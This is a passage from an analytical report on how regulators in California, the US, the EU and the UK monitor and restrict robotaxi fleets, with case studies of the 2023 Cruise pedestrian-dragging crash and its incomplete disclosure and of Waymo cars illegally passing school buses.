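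Two further certifications cover changes in traffic laws and streets. The company commits to updating the ADS by the effective date of any change in the state's vehicle code or local ordinances that affects driving in the ODD. It also certifies that it has a process for continually updating its maps as streets change, including by using reliable public information where appropriate. Under the first certification, a company that learns of a new ban on right turns on red only after its ADS makes an illegal turn has already missed the deadline for the update.

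A company needs a new approval and an updated description of the safety case to add new areas or road types, raise its maximum speed by more than 15 mph, or remove a restriction such as "no operation in snow". It normally also has to drive another 25,000 test miles, or more for heavy trucks. Closing an area is not on the list of changes that need approval, so an operator can narrow its approved scope of operation the same day.

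### What the DMV hears about afterwards

Once a permit is in force, information reaches the DMV by several routes.

| Information | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Crash reports that the company must also send to NHTSA | The federal deadline |
| Cars that became immobilised | Every quarter |
| Miles driven by each vehicle | Every quarter |
| A police officer's notice of an alleged traffic violation | 72 hours, or 24 if the officer asks for priority review |
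| A safety defect reported to NHTSA | The same day |

Officers could issue these notices from 1 July 2026. A notice gives the DMV a record that did not come from the company, though it is not a fine. The DMV can also demand details about a particular incident, including in response to a credible report from the public or on a publicly accessible platform, such as a passenger's video. If it suspects an imminent hazard, it can shorten the company's deadline to respond. It can ask for the sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision.

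The rule requires too little data on exposure, meaning how often the cars encounter a given condition. The DMV can use total mileage to calculate immobilisations per mile, but the rule does not require a count of miles driven in heavy rain or of stopped school buses encountered. Without those counts, the department can't tell whether the cars are encountering a condition more often or have become worse at handling it. The routine reports on deployed cars also include few leading indicators. They leave out certain braking events that an applicant must report from the year before its application.

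The list does include immobilisation, which matters after the blocked fire engines in San Francisco. A measure that deals directly with such cases took effect on the same day as the notices. For lighter vehicles that drive without a human fallback, the manufacturer must certify that it will direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of a message from an emergency official. A fire department can restrict a fleet around a burning building without showing that the cars have done anything wrong. The restriction lasts as long as the official specifies.

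### From a smaller area to a revoked permit

The DMV can restrict a fleet when the circumstances do not call for full suspension or revocation. It may cut the number of cars, shrink the ODD, limit the hours or require a person in the vehicle. The state's 2026 order on freeway driving was a restriction, whereas its 2023 action against the robotaxi company Cruise was a suspension.

The DMV ordinarily begins by giving 30 days' written notice. Grounds for an order include an unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury, misleading information in any submission, a missed deadline for answering the DMV, and failure to comply with the deployment rules. The company can ask for a hearing within ten days of receiving the order. If the DMV hasn't held the hearing and decided by the date the order is due to take effect, it must postpone the order.

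The DMV can issue an order with immediate effect if deployment poses an imminent hazard, the company has misrepresented safety information or deployed functions it never disclosed, or its cars are subject to an open federal recall of the ADS. The company then has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request. The order stays in force in the meantime.

The difference between "unreasonable risk" and "imminent hazard" can therefore mean another 30 days of driving, which is more than 4 million miles for a fleet that covers a million miles a week. The deployment rules set no numerical threshold for either term. The unreasonable-risk ground and the power to impose an immediate restriction also both refer to "testing on public roads", although these rules concern deployment. An operator might exploit this wording in a dispute, but the separate list of grounds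 for immediate action does refer to deployment, so the DMV could still stop an imminent hazard.

To get a restriction lifted, the company submits data describing how it has dealt with the deficiencies. The DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied. The rules set no minimum mileage or statistical test, so the department decides how strict the standard is. As with the map update described earlier, a few good weeks may be due to chance.

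### A recall with no car called back

Federal law relies on defect reporting and recalls. A manufacturer that finds a safety-related defect has five working days to report it to NHTSA. It must then notify owners and fix the defect free of charge. If it refuses, NHTSA can investigate and order a recall, although manufacturers usually file one before NHTSA orders it.

The legal definition of a defect includes defects in performance, and a defect relates to safety if it creates an unreasonable risk of accidents or injury. A functional insufficiency in driving software can therefore count as a safety-related defect.

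The recall procedure developed around private owners, who had to bring their cars to a garage. A robotaxi company usually controls its whole fleet, so it can install new software in every car before it files the recall report, or soon after. In June 2024 Waymo recalled 672 cars after one of them hit a telephone pole in an alley in Phoenix. It installed new software and a map that showed the hard edge of the road when the cars were at their depots for routine maintenance, and did not have to withdraw the fleet.

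Such a recall is still useful because it puts on public record what went wrong, how many vehicles had the weakness and what the company changed. It doesn't establish that the change works, which NHTSA has to examine separately if incidents continue. A recall also doesn't require the company to keep the cars off the road until they are repaired, and NHTSA issues no general operating permit that it could suspend.

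California's permit system fills part of this gap. The DMV may immediately suspend cars whose ADS is under an open recall, but only those cars. If a company updates its whole fleet before filing the recall, few or no cars are left for the DMV to suspend on this ground. This gives the company a good reason to repair quickly, and perhaps also to choose the remedy it can install fastest.

The United States has no federal safety standard specifically for ADSs. On 31 July 2026, NHTSA began collecting comments on an update to its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, data reporting and monitoring after deployment. The comment period runs for a year, and the agency may extend it. Until Congress or NHTSA adopts binding rules, crash reports and the defect procedure remain the main federal tools.

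### The European Union and the United Kingdom

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets binding EU rules for fully automated vehicles that operate in a predefined area, on a fixed route between two hubs, or in automated valet parking. It is in force, and the current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. A Commission amendment adds separate technical requirements for valet parking. Manufacturers must show that the ADS is free of unreasonable risk throughout its lifetime and must report in-service data to the approval authority. The general EU regulation on vehicle approval, 2018/858, lets national authorities demand corrections, restrict vehicles or have them recalled when they present a serious risk. Member states also keep the right to regulate how automated vehicles operate in their traffic, so EU approval does not by itself entitle a company to run an automated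 taxi service there.

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 became law in May of that year, but its main scheme depends on further regulations. In 2025 the government said it aimed to complete them in the second half of 2027 and to offer permits for pilot taxi and bus services from spring 2026. Under the Act, a vehicle needs authorisation as self-driving, and a company must take responsibility for how it drives. The government must write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and impose fines. Unusually, the Act also requires the government itself to monitor how authorised vehicles perform in general and to publish a report every year.

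### A report, a risk, a defect or a hazard

The laws differ in what prompts an authority to look, and in what it has to find before it can act.

| Law | What can prompt a closer look | What justifies intervention | Who intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185, once in force | A reported occurrence | The vehicles no longer meet the requirements | The authority that granted the approval |
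| California, with 30 days' notice | A company report, a police notice or a credible public report | Unreasonable risk or a breach of the rules | The DMV |
| California, at once | The same | An imminent hazard, an open recall or misrepresentation | The DMV |
| US federal law | Crash reports, complaints or the company's own analysis | A safety-related defect | The manufacturer, or NHTSA by order |
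| EU | Data from service or checks by authorities | Serious risk or non-compliance | National authorities |
| UK, once in force | Government monitoring or an incident | The vehicle no longer meets the conditions of its authorisation | The government |

The right-turn example shows how much the required finding matters. There, a fleet makes ten illegal turns a day at a junction whose turn ban is missing from the map. In California, a police officer can issue a notice after the first turn. The DMV can cite the company's promise to update the ADS in time, without having to estimate how dangerous the turns are.

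NHTSA would have to argue that the missing map entry creates an unreasonable risk to safety, which is harder to show for one junction where nobody has been hurt. The EU regulation defines unreasonable risk as an "overall level of risk" higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Ten bad turns among thousands of trips would barely change that overall level, so an authority would do better to rely on the duty to obey traffic rules, which is also in the UN texts.

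A breach of a traffic rule is easier to prove because one recording can establish it, whereas a finding about risk requires data on exposure and severity, and usually a comparison with human drivers. But some hazards break no rule. A car that keeps the normal distance behind a truck with ice on its roof is driving legally, and many robotaxis that stopped out of caution were within the law until they blocked a fire engine. Regulators have to prove that such behavior is risky, and for that they need the counts that California's reports leave out.

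### Should the law contain a number?

None of these laws sets a failure rate at which an authority must restrict or withdraw a fleet. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft GTR avoids a single, bright-line performance metric. California's rules contain many figures, but these cover test miles, deadlines and response times. American courts have also been reluctant to set a failure rate. In a 1975 case about broken truck wheels, a federal appeals court held that a vehicle part is defective if it fails a significant number of times in normal operation, and that what counts as "significant" depends on the facts of each case.

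The EU comes closest to setting a numerical threshold for restricting a fleet. A footnote in Annex II of Regulation 2022/1426 gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one in 10 million hours, as an indicative criterion for bringing an ADS to market. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify doing so. The figure would be nearly useless as a trigger for restriction, because a fleet would need about 30 million hours without a death to show with 95% confidence that it meets the criterion. A thousand cars that each drive ten hours a day would take more than eight years to accumulate those hours.

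A legal threshold for more frequent events, such as illegal turns or blocked emergency vehicles, is a more serious proposal. Operators would know in advance what would make them lose their permit. The threshold would also protect a regulator from pressure, since staff would not have to defend a judgement about "unreasonable" risk against a company with more engineers and better data. It could also save time, because a regulation could impose a mild restriction as soon as a sequential test raises an alarm.

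But a simple rate treats small and large fleets badly. Take an invented limit of one serious event per million miles:

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles in a month | 200,000 | 20 million |
| Serious events | 1 | 30 |
| Observed rate per million miles | 5 | 1.5 |
| 95% lower bound | 0.26 | 1.08 |

Fleet A's observed rate is more than three times fleet B's, but its single event is compatible with a true rate far below the limit. For fleet B, even the lower bound exceeds the limit. A law based on observed rates would restrict A first, on much weaker evidence. Using lower bounds instead would restrict only B, but it would let a small operator with a dangerous system keep operating for months. The legislator might reasonably choose one rule for a new fleet and the other for a fleet with years of driving behind it.

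A company could also improve a legally required metric without making its cars safer. If the law counted hard braking, a company could lower the count by making its cars brake later. If it counted only crashes per mile, a company could lower the rate by adding easy miles on quiet roads at night, while its cars handled school buses no better than before. Even a well-chosen indicator becomes less useful as driving conditions change, and amending a regulation takes longer than amending a safety case.

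It isn't yet clear which indicators should be written into law. In October 2026 the European Commission presented a study to the UN drafting group that tested time- and distance-based measures on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883, against 0.832 for the time to collision. That is respectable for research, but as with the image detectors, the measure would produce a great many false alarms if crashes are rare. The data also come from SHRP2, an American study of human drivers, so the figures may not apply to an ADS that keeps its distance differently.

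For now, the law should probably require numerical thresholds without setting their values in statute. The operator would propose a threshold for each important claim in its safety case, and the authority would accept or reject it before granting the permit. If a threshold was crossed, the operator would have to report within days and apply a restriction agreed in advance, unless it could show why the claim still held. The authority could tighten thresholds as evidence accumulated. This would still require judgement, but the operator would have to justify its thresholds in advance.

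## A full withdrawal in 2023: Cruise in San Francisco

Thresholds and reporting duties are useful only if the operator tells the authority what its cars did. On 2 October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, dragged an injured woman about 20 feet along a street in San Francisco. Cruise did not mention the dragging when it briefed state and federal safety regulators the next day. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company's robotaxi service never resumed.

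Most of the public evidence comes from two investigations that Cruise commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise had told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent looked for the technical cause. Cruise (2024) released both reports in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid passenger services. Koopman (2024) combined them into one timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. He advises readers to assume that both reports put the company in the best possible light. The public version of Exponent's analysis also has many redactions.

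### From green light to final stop

At about 9:29 pm, a Cruise car without passengers and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman stepped onto the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her at 21.7 mph without braking first, and later fled. The impact threw her into the Cruise car's path.

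The times in the table count from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.7 | The software predicts that the woman will cross the car's lane; the car keeps accelerating |
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan meet, but the software does not consider a collision between them |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −2.0 | The software loses track of her and from then on recognises her only intermittently |
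| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The software sends commands to steer and brake |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again to pull over, with her underneath |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

According to Exponent, the car could have avoided her completely if it had started to brake when she entered its lane. The stopping formula for fog gives a similar answer. She was 6.6 m away and the car was travelling at 8.2 m/s. If its brakes took 0.2 seconds to respond, it would have needed to decelerate at about 7 m/s², which is hard but possible on a dry road. The software took about half a second to send the braking command. By then only about 2 m remained, which was too short for any ordinary brakes to stop the car.

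Koopman also criticises what the Cruise car did before the Nissan hit the pedestrian. The Cruise car more than doubled its speed in the 2.6 seconds she spent crossing its lane, because its software predicted with high confidence that she would leave the lane in time. California law requires drivers to slow down when they approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Some Cruise staff called it unrealistic to expect the car to keep tracking her through the first crash. Koopman replies that at least some human drivers would have braked or swerved when they saw a person hit in the next lane.

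### Why the car drove on

The second movement is the more revealing failure because the car had already stopped and no longer had to react quickly. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists the three errors that Exponent blamed: the software failed to determine where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and exactly where the car itself was.

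The first two errors are connected. The software classified the collision using the objects it had been tracking just before impact. By then the woman was so close that the car's body largely hid her from its lidar. The software recorded a side impact and, instead of keeping the car still, began pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition.

The pullover could have continued for up to 100 feet, but it ended after 20 because the woman's body resisted the car's motion and made a front wheel spin. The software treated the spin as a problem with the car's ability to move. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them.

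Exponent found no failure of hardware or software, so this was a functional insufficiency. The system could not reliably establish where a person was after a collision, but it could move the car without human approval. The triggering condition was that another vehicle knocked a person into the car's lane, and the person was then hidden beneath the car's sensors. The assumption that leaving the traffic lane after a collision reduces the risk is reasonable for a scraped door, but it failed here because someone was under the car.

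The crash was an unknown hazardous scenario of the kind that testing before approval is supposed to make rare. It wasn't a distribution shift in the usual sense, because nothing about the junction had changed since California approved the cars. An image detector would have been unlikely to flag the street before the crash, and rejecting an unusual image afterwards would have helped only if the car had then stayed stopped.

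The software had braked because it treated the object ahead as a possible vulnerable road user. About two seconds later, it moved the car without checking whether the object was one. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) describes this as forgetting a presumed pedestrian and suggests that the car should have waited for remote confirmation before moving.

The wait could have been short, because remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact. One of them saw it already pulling over. Koopman suspects that complaints about stranded robotaxis blocking traffic had encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the lane quickly. If so, an attempt to keep cars from blocking traffic made this crash worse.

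Before a meeting with NHTSA, Cruise staff prepared a different explanation, that the car had pulled over by design because remote staff in Arizona had classed the collision as minor. But the car moved off a twentieth of a second after it stopped, before the remote staff could have judged the collision.

### Six hours to reach the engineers

Cruise's staff and contractors had the essential facts almost immediately, but the company was slow to connect them. Remote staff saw the woman on the bonnet and heard the bumps. A contractor at the scene found blood and skin two or three car lengths behind the stopped car and photographed the trail. The incident team still classed the crash as minor at first, and raised it to the highest level only after two hours.

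At 3:45 am, more than six hours after the crash, the director of systems integrity told colleagues in a group chat that the car had moved with the woman beneath it. He had worked this out from the remote assistance data. The complete 45-second video had been available since 2:14 am, but the system notified nobody until 6:28 am, when it had processed all the car's other data.

That afternoon, the safety and engineering teams asked whether Cruise should ground the fleet until it had a quick fix to help the cars detect people near or under them. Chief executive Kyle Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify grounding the fleet, given its overall record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case".

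Cruise counted this as the first pedestrian injury in over five million miles, but that record was weaker evidence than it seemed. With one event in five million miles, the 95% upper bound is about one injury per million miles and the lower bound about one per 100 million. How often a car injures a pedestrian also depends largely on exposure, whereas the engineers were worried about what a car does once a person is underneath it. In the only known case of that, Cruise's car failed.

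Vogt could fairly have argued that such a crash was unlikely to happen again within days. But Cruise could have kept its cars in service and made them stay where they were after any contact with a possible pedestrian until remote staff had checked the cameras, though this would have blocked some lanes.

### What Cruise showed, and to whom

More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before Cruise met with officials on 3 October. The company planned to play the full video in those meetings and answer questions.

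| Audience | What Cruise showed on 3 October | Did Cruise mention the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| City transport, police and fire officials | The full video | Yes |
| NHTSA | A video interrupted by connection problems; the complete file that afternoon | No |
| California DMV | Disputed | No |
| Reporters | A video that ended around the moment of impact | No |

At the meeting with NHTSA, the video kept freezing. Two participants recalled that the presenter also paused it after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. Cruise's lawyers had identified the second movement as the biggest issue and had prepared an answer, but nobody raised it. When a NHTSA official asked whether remote staff and the sensors could detect a trapped pedestrian, the presenter said both could.

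The DMV maintained that the video Cruise showed it ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise participants interviewed remembered playing the full version, although one agreed with the DMV. A forensic check of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel thought it more likely that Cruise had played or tried to play the full video, but the firm interviewed no regulators. It also said the dispute was beside the point, because Cruise clearly never told the DMV in words that its car had dragged the woman.

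Cruise falsely told reporters that the car had stopped completely right after the impact. Its communications staff wrote this statement before they knew it was false, but kept giving it out on 3 October after senior members of the team had learned of the dragging. The team was preoccupied with early news stories that blamed Cruise and left out the Nissan.

Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also omitted the dragging, although NHTSA requires a description of events before, during and after a crash. The paralegal who drafted the report didn't know about the dragging, and according to Koopman, the deputy general counsel and the communications director approved the draft. In a second report about a week later, Cruise stated that it had nothing to add. Only the third report, in early November, described the pullover, after General Motors had pressed for it.

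Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that Cruise deliberately tried to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an adversarial attitude towards them. That conclusion is plausible for the company as a whole, since Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours. It is harder to reconcile with the recollections of several employees, some second-hand, that colleagues felt lucky the DMV had not noticed the dragging.

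### Consequences of the crash and of the silence

The driving failure led mainly to federal action. On 16 October NHTSA opened an investigation into whether Cruise cars were careful enough around pedestrians. The investigation covered this crash and three other incidents, two of which the agency knew about only from social media. In early November Cruise recalled 950 cars.

Cruise's failure to disclose mattered more in California. In its suspension order of 24 October, the DMV accused Cruise of not disclosing the pullover and said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. On 1 December the CPUC ordered Cruise to explain why it should not be punished for giving incomplete information and making misleading public comments. The DMV also said in its order that the pullover had increased the risk of further injury, so the suspension did not rest on nondisclosure alone.

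Nobody can know what the DMV would have done if Cruise had described the whole incident on the first morning. In August, after Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews and one had collided with a fire engine, the DMV had got the company to halve its fleet voluntarily. The department's only formal powers at the time were to suspend or revoke a permit, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The August reduction suggests that the DMV preferred a partial measure when the operator cooperated, although dragging a person is a stronger reason to stop a fleet than blocking a road.

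Quinn Emanuel calls the suspension a self-inflicted wound, an expected conclusion since the firm's task was to examine disclosure, not safety. Koopman's similar view carries more weight because he also harshly criticizes the engineering. He considers the failure to communicate, rather than the crash, arguably the main reason Cruise had to shut down.

Cruise stopped driverless operation in California on the day of the order and halted its road operations in the following weeks. Vogt resigned, and Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that nine executives lost their jobs and Cruise laid off 24% of its staff. General Motors announced in late 2024 that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, but it kept the technology for driver assistance in private cars. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a human driver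 in California, so the case does not show what evidence would have been enough for a return.

In an earlier California case, the company did return to testing. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a sign after tiny rounding errors caused its automated driving system (ADS) to shut down. The DMV withdrew the company's permit, Pony.ai corrected the code, and by late 2022 it could test again with a safety driver. Pony.ai had a specific software error to repair, whereas Cruise had to show that its cars could correctly interpret the aftermath of a collision and that regulators could believe what the company told them.

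### When the operator controls the evidence

A regulator monitoring a fleet needs the operator to describe everything the car did in a crash, including after the impact. Cruise's first report to NHTSA would have appeared in crash statistics as a case of a human driver knocking a pedestrian into a robotaxi's path. That was true, but the report left out what the robotaxi did next, which pointed to a weakness in Cruise's software. Based on that report, a safety performance indicator (SPI) for cars that move off with a person nearby would have stayed at zero.

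A video cannot replace such a description. Officials who see a shocking crash for the first time, on a poor connection and in several camera views at once, may miss what happens at the edge of one view. The operator has already studied the logs, so it should name the behaviour that worries its own engineers. At Cruise, doing so would have required one person who knew all the facts and was responsible for every briefing and report. Instead, different staff attended different meetings, and some first learned of the second movement from the video they were showing.

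Regulators also need sources that the operator doesn't control. In this case there were several, because rescuers had found the woman under the car and city officials had seen the full video. *Forbes* published the first report of the dragging on 6 October, quoting a San Francisco politician. A near miss on an empty street would have had no such witnesses.

California has since given the DMV milder restrictions to choose from and extended crash reporting to deployed cars. In 2023 Cruise had concluded that the DMV's form for describing a crash applied only to test cars, so the department relied heavily on the meeting. The milder restrictions may make it less risky for a company to admit a weakness, since it no longer faces only a choice between voluntary limits and losing its permit.

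The new reporting duty alone would not have been enough to inform the department of the dragging, because a copy of Cruise's federal report would have omitted it too. The department can request sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision, but that data would have ended too early to show the dragging, although the department can also demand further details of an incident.

A rule could require operators to send the regulator an unedited recording of any crash that injures someone, running until the car leaves the scene. Cruise's system had the full video ready less than five hours after the crash. If it had automatically sent a copy to the DMV, officials would have had it nine hours before they met with the company.

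## School buses in 2025 and 2026: a fix that had to be checked

Cruise could leave the dragging out of its reports partly because it held most of the recordings. The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) in Texas had its own recordings, from cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. District police fine the owner of any vehicle that illegally passes a bus with its stop arm out. By February 2026 the cameras had recorded 25 illegal passes by Waymo's robotaxis.

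The district didn't know about the problem at first because its bus drivers had reported nothing. Staff reviewed the video only after a case in Atlanta, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes the Atlanta case: a Waymo car came out of a side street, crossed in front of a stopped bus close to children getting off, and drove past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025. Because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought similar incidents had likely already happened.

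### Why the cars moved off too early

Waymo explained in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), that cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

Waymo had designed its software to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes judged that its own car, while waiting for a school bus, was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car to clear the way. The priority-vehicle features had been in service earlier without causing this behaviour, so testing either those features or the new predictions alone might not have revealed the problem.

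Waymo's own software update had raised the mishandling rate, and no image detector would have flagged the change. Exposure to school buses rose at about the same time because the Austin school year began on 19 August, so violations per mile would probably have increased that autumn even with the old software.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the August release broadly |
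| 22 September | First known case, which Waymo finds through its own field monitoring |
| 25 September | First of 12 citations that Waymo links to the defect |
| 30 October | The Field Safety Committee decides to release a correction ahead of schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the correction in all affected cars |
| 14 November | Last of the 12 citations |
| 2 December | The Safety Board decides on a recall |
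| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 cars |

Waymo's monitoring found the September case even though it had not led to a citation. But the company kept its cars on the road during school bus hours while it installed the fix, and at least five of the Austin incidents happened during the rollout.

### Twelve citations and nineteen incidents

Austin ISD counted 19 incidents in its letter to Waymo dated 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). The district included every illegal pass on video from 19 August to 14 November, the dates given in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Waymo's filing lists 12 citations nationwide because it includes only those the company attributed to this defect.

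Waymo therefore did not link at least seven of the Austin incidents to the defect. Other evidence suggests more than one cause. Atlanta's schools had recorded cases since May, before the August release, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). NewsNation reported in *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* that some of the Austin cars did not stop at all.

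The district complained that five of the 19 incidents happened after Waymo assured it, in a letter of 5 November, that software updates were in place. But the rollout began only that day, and all 19 incidents happened before the rollout ended. Some of the cars in the five later incidents may still have had the old software. Waymo's assurance therefore seems to have been premature, but we can't conclude from those incidents that the correction failed.

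### After the rollout

Later incidents are better evidence. By 1 December, Waymo had received a 20th citation, which the district said came after the fix, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists four more violations, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. One further case by 10 February brought the total since the rollout to six.

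The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, published preliminary findings on the January case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo car stopped for the bus and sent remote assistance a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

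Changing how Waymo's software treats priority vehicles could not have prevented this incident, because the car was waiting correctly until a person gave it the wrong answer. Waymo's correction may have completely removed the original error and still left cars that pass school buses for other reasons. Checking the correction therefore requires counting later incidents and establishing the cause of each.

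The district had tried to help with testing. In early December it provided a parking lot and seven buses of different makes, and Waymo brought two cars for four hours. If each car had approached a bus every five minutes, the test would have produced 96 encounters. Even a perfect record would have shown only that the failure rate was at most about 1 in 32 under the ISO annex's rule. Such a session can reveal a pattern of lights that the software misreads, but it is far too short to confirm that a rare failure has been fixed. A parking lot also lacks most of the traffic that could make the software treat a waiting car as an obstruction.

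### Fewer incidents, but how many buses?

The district recorded 19 incidents in the 13 weeks up to 17 November and six in the following 12 weeks. If the correction had no effect and conditions stayed the same, the chance of six or fewer of the 25 incidents falling in the later period would be about 1%.

But the later period includes Thanksgiving and the Christmas holidays. If those breaks removed three weeks of school, the six incidents happened in nine school weeks, and the chance rises to about 6%. The 95% range for the change in incidents per school week then runs from an 85% fall to a 19% rise.

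School weeks are also only a substitute for the number of stopped buses the cars met. The table shows how much the answer depends on that number. It uses nine school weeks for the later period and does not account for chance.

| Stopped buses met per school week after the correction | Change in violations per encounter |
|---|---|
| Half as many as before | −9% |
| The same number | −54% |
| Twice as many | −77% |

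Waymo's only published figure for how often its cars encounter school buses is vague. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, who wrote in January 2026 that the cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the United States. Dividing Austin's incidents by a national total would understate the rate there, and Peña's "encounters" may include moving buses.

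In a December 2025 information request, NHTSA asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Without a published answer, outsiders can tell that the violations continued, but not how much the correction reduced the risk.

### The federal query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars to examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after 17 November 2025, but the agency keeps the total confidential.

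The public counts suggest otherwise. Austin and Atlanta together had reported 25 incidents by that date, and only nine more had become known by February. NHTSA may have information from Waymo or other places that the two districts did not publish, or it may have left out some of their earlier cases.

A majority of incidents after the remedy doesn't by itself mean that the remedy failed. If NHTSA's count runs to autumn 2026, it covers almost a year after the remedy and a much shorter period of school before it, so most incidents could come after the remedy even if it had halved the rate. If the count ends in early 2026, the periods are more similar, and a majority after the remedy would suggest that it achieved little, unless exposure or reporting had increased.

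Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. If the claim about citations is true, it is fairly strong evidence that something improved. Excluding the summer holidays, about 20 school weeks passed between the end of March and the query. Even if incidents averaged only one every four school weeks, roughly the lowest rate compatible with Austin's winter count, the chance of none in 20 weeks would be below 1%.

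Changes made after the November correction might have caused the improvement, which would leave open NHTSA's question about the original remedy. Citations also miss any violations that nobody filmed or saw. The Los Angeles school district told Blad that it had no documented violations, but that is reassuring only if the district had a reliable way to detect them.

### Better than human drivers?

Peña said in December 2025 that the correction had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers", as KSAT reported in *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025). Human drivers set a low standard, since Austin ISD had issued more than 7,000 citations that school year by mid-January, and five other vehicles passed the same bus in the case the NTSB described. Checking Waymo's claim requires the number of violations per stopped bus for both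 Waymo vehicles and human drivers, and the company has not published those rates.

*Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses*, in School Transportation News, compares violations per vehicle. It finds one for every 263 ordinary vehicles in greater Austin and one for every four Waymo cars, about 65 times the rate. By this measure, Waymo looks much worse than human drivers.

That ratio is no more reliable than Waymo's claim. Two million miles a week across some 3,000 robotaxis is about 650 miles per car, probably around three times what a typical private car covers. Many of the 2.1 million vehicles in the comparison may also rarely drive near an Austin ISD bus. These differences could account for much of the gap, but nobody can calculate how much without counting encounters with buses.

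The district's assistant police chief, Travis Pickford, compared repeat citations. About 98% of those cited in the first term did not receive a second citation, whereas Waymo received many. This doesn't show that people learn from their fines, because when only 1 vehicle in 263 is cited at all, few would be cited twice even if the fines had no effect. Waymo's citations also cover about 100 cars in the city. The comparison is more persuasive as a point about shared software, since Waymo can correct every car at once and a violation after the correction needs an explanation.

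### The district asks for a pause

In its November letter, Austin ISD demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm until the company had completed deeper software changes and could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. The letter described a car that drove past a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

In the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating during those hours or planned to. Waymo refused. It considered its software changes sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

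The district's case was strongest during the rollout. Waymo already knew the cause, some cars still had the defective software, and a pause of less than two weeks would have prevented the five incidents the district complained about.

After the rollout, the district's demand was harder to justify as written. No amount of testing can guarantee perfect compliance, so a pause of more than eight hours each school day could have lasted indefinitely. Waymo could have offered a narrower restriction, such as avoiding streets with bus stops at loading times until its vehicles had completed an agreed number of school bus encounters without incident. The district could ask for this but had no permit to withdraw if Waymo refused. Fines for all 25 violations, at $300 each, would total $7,500.

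### An officer hidden from view

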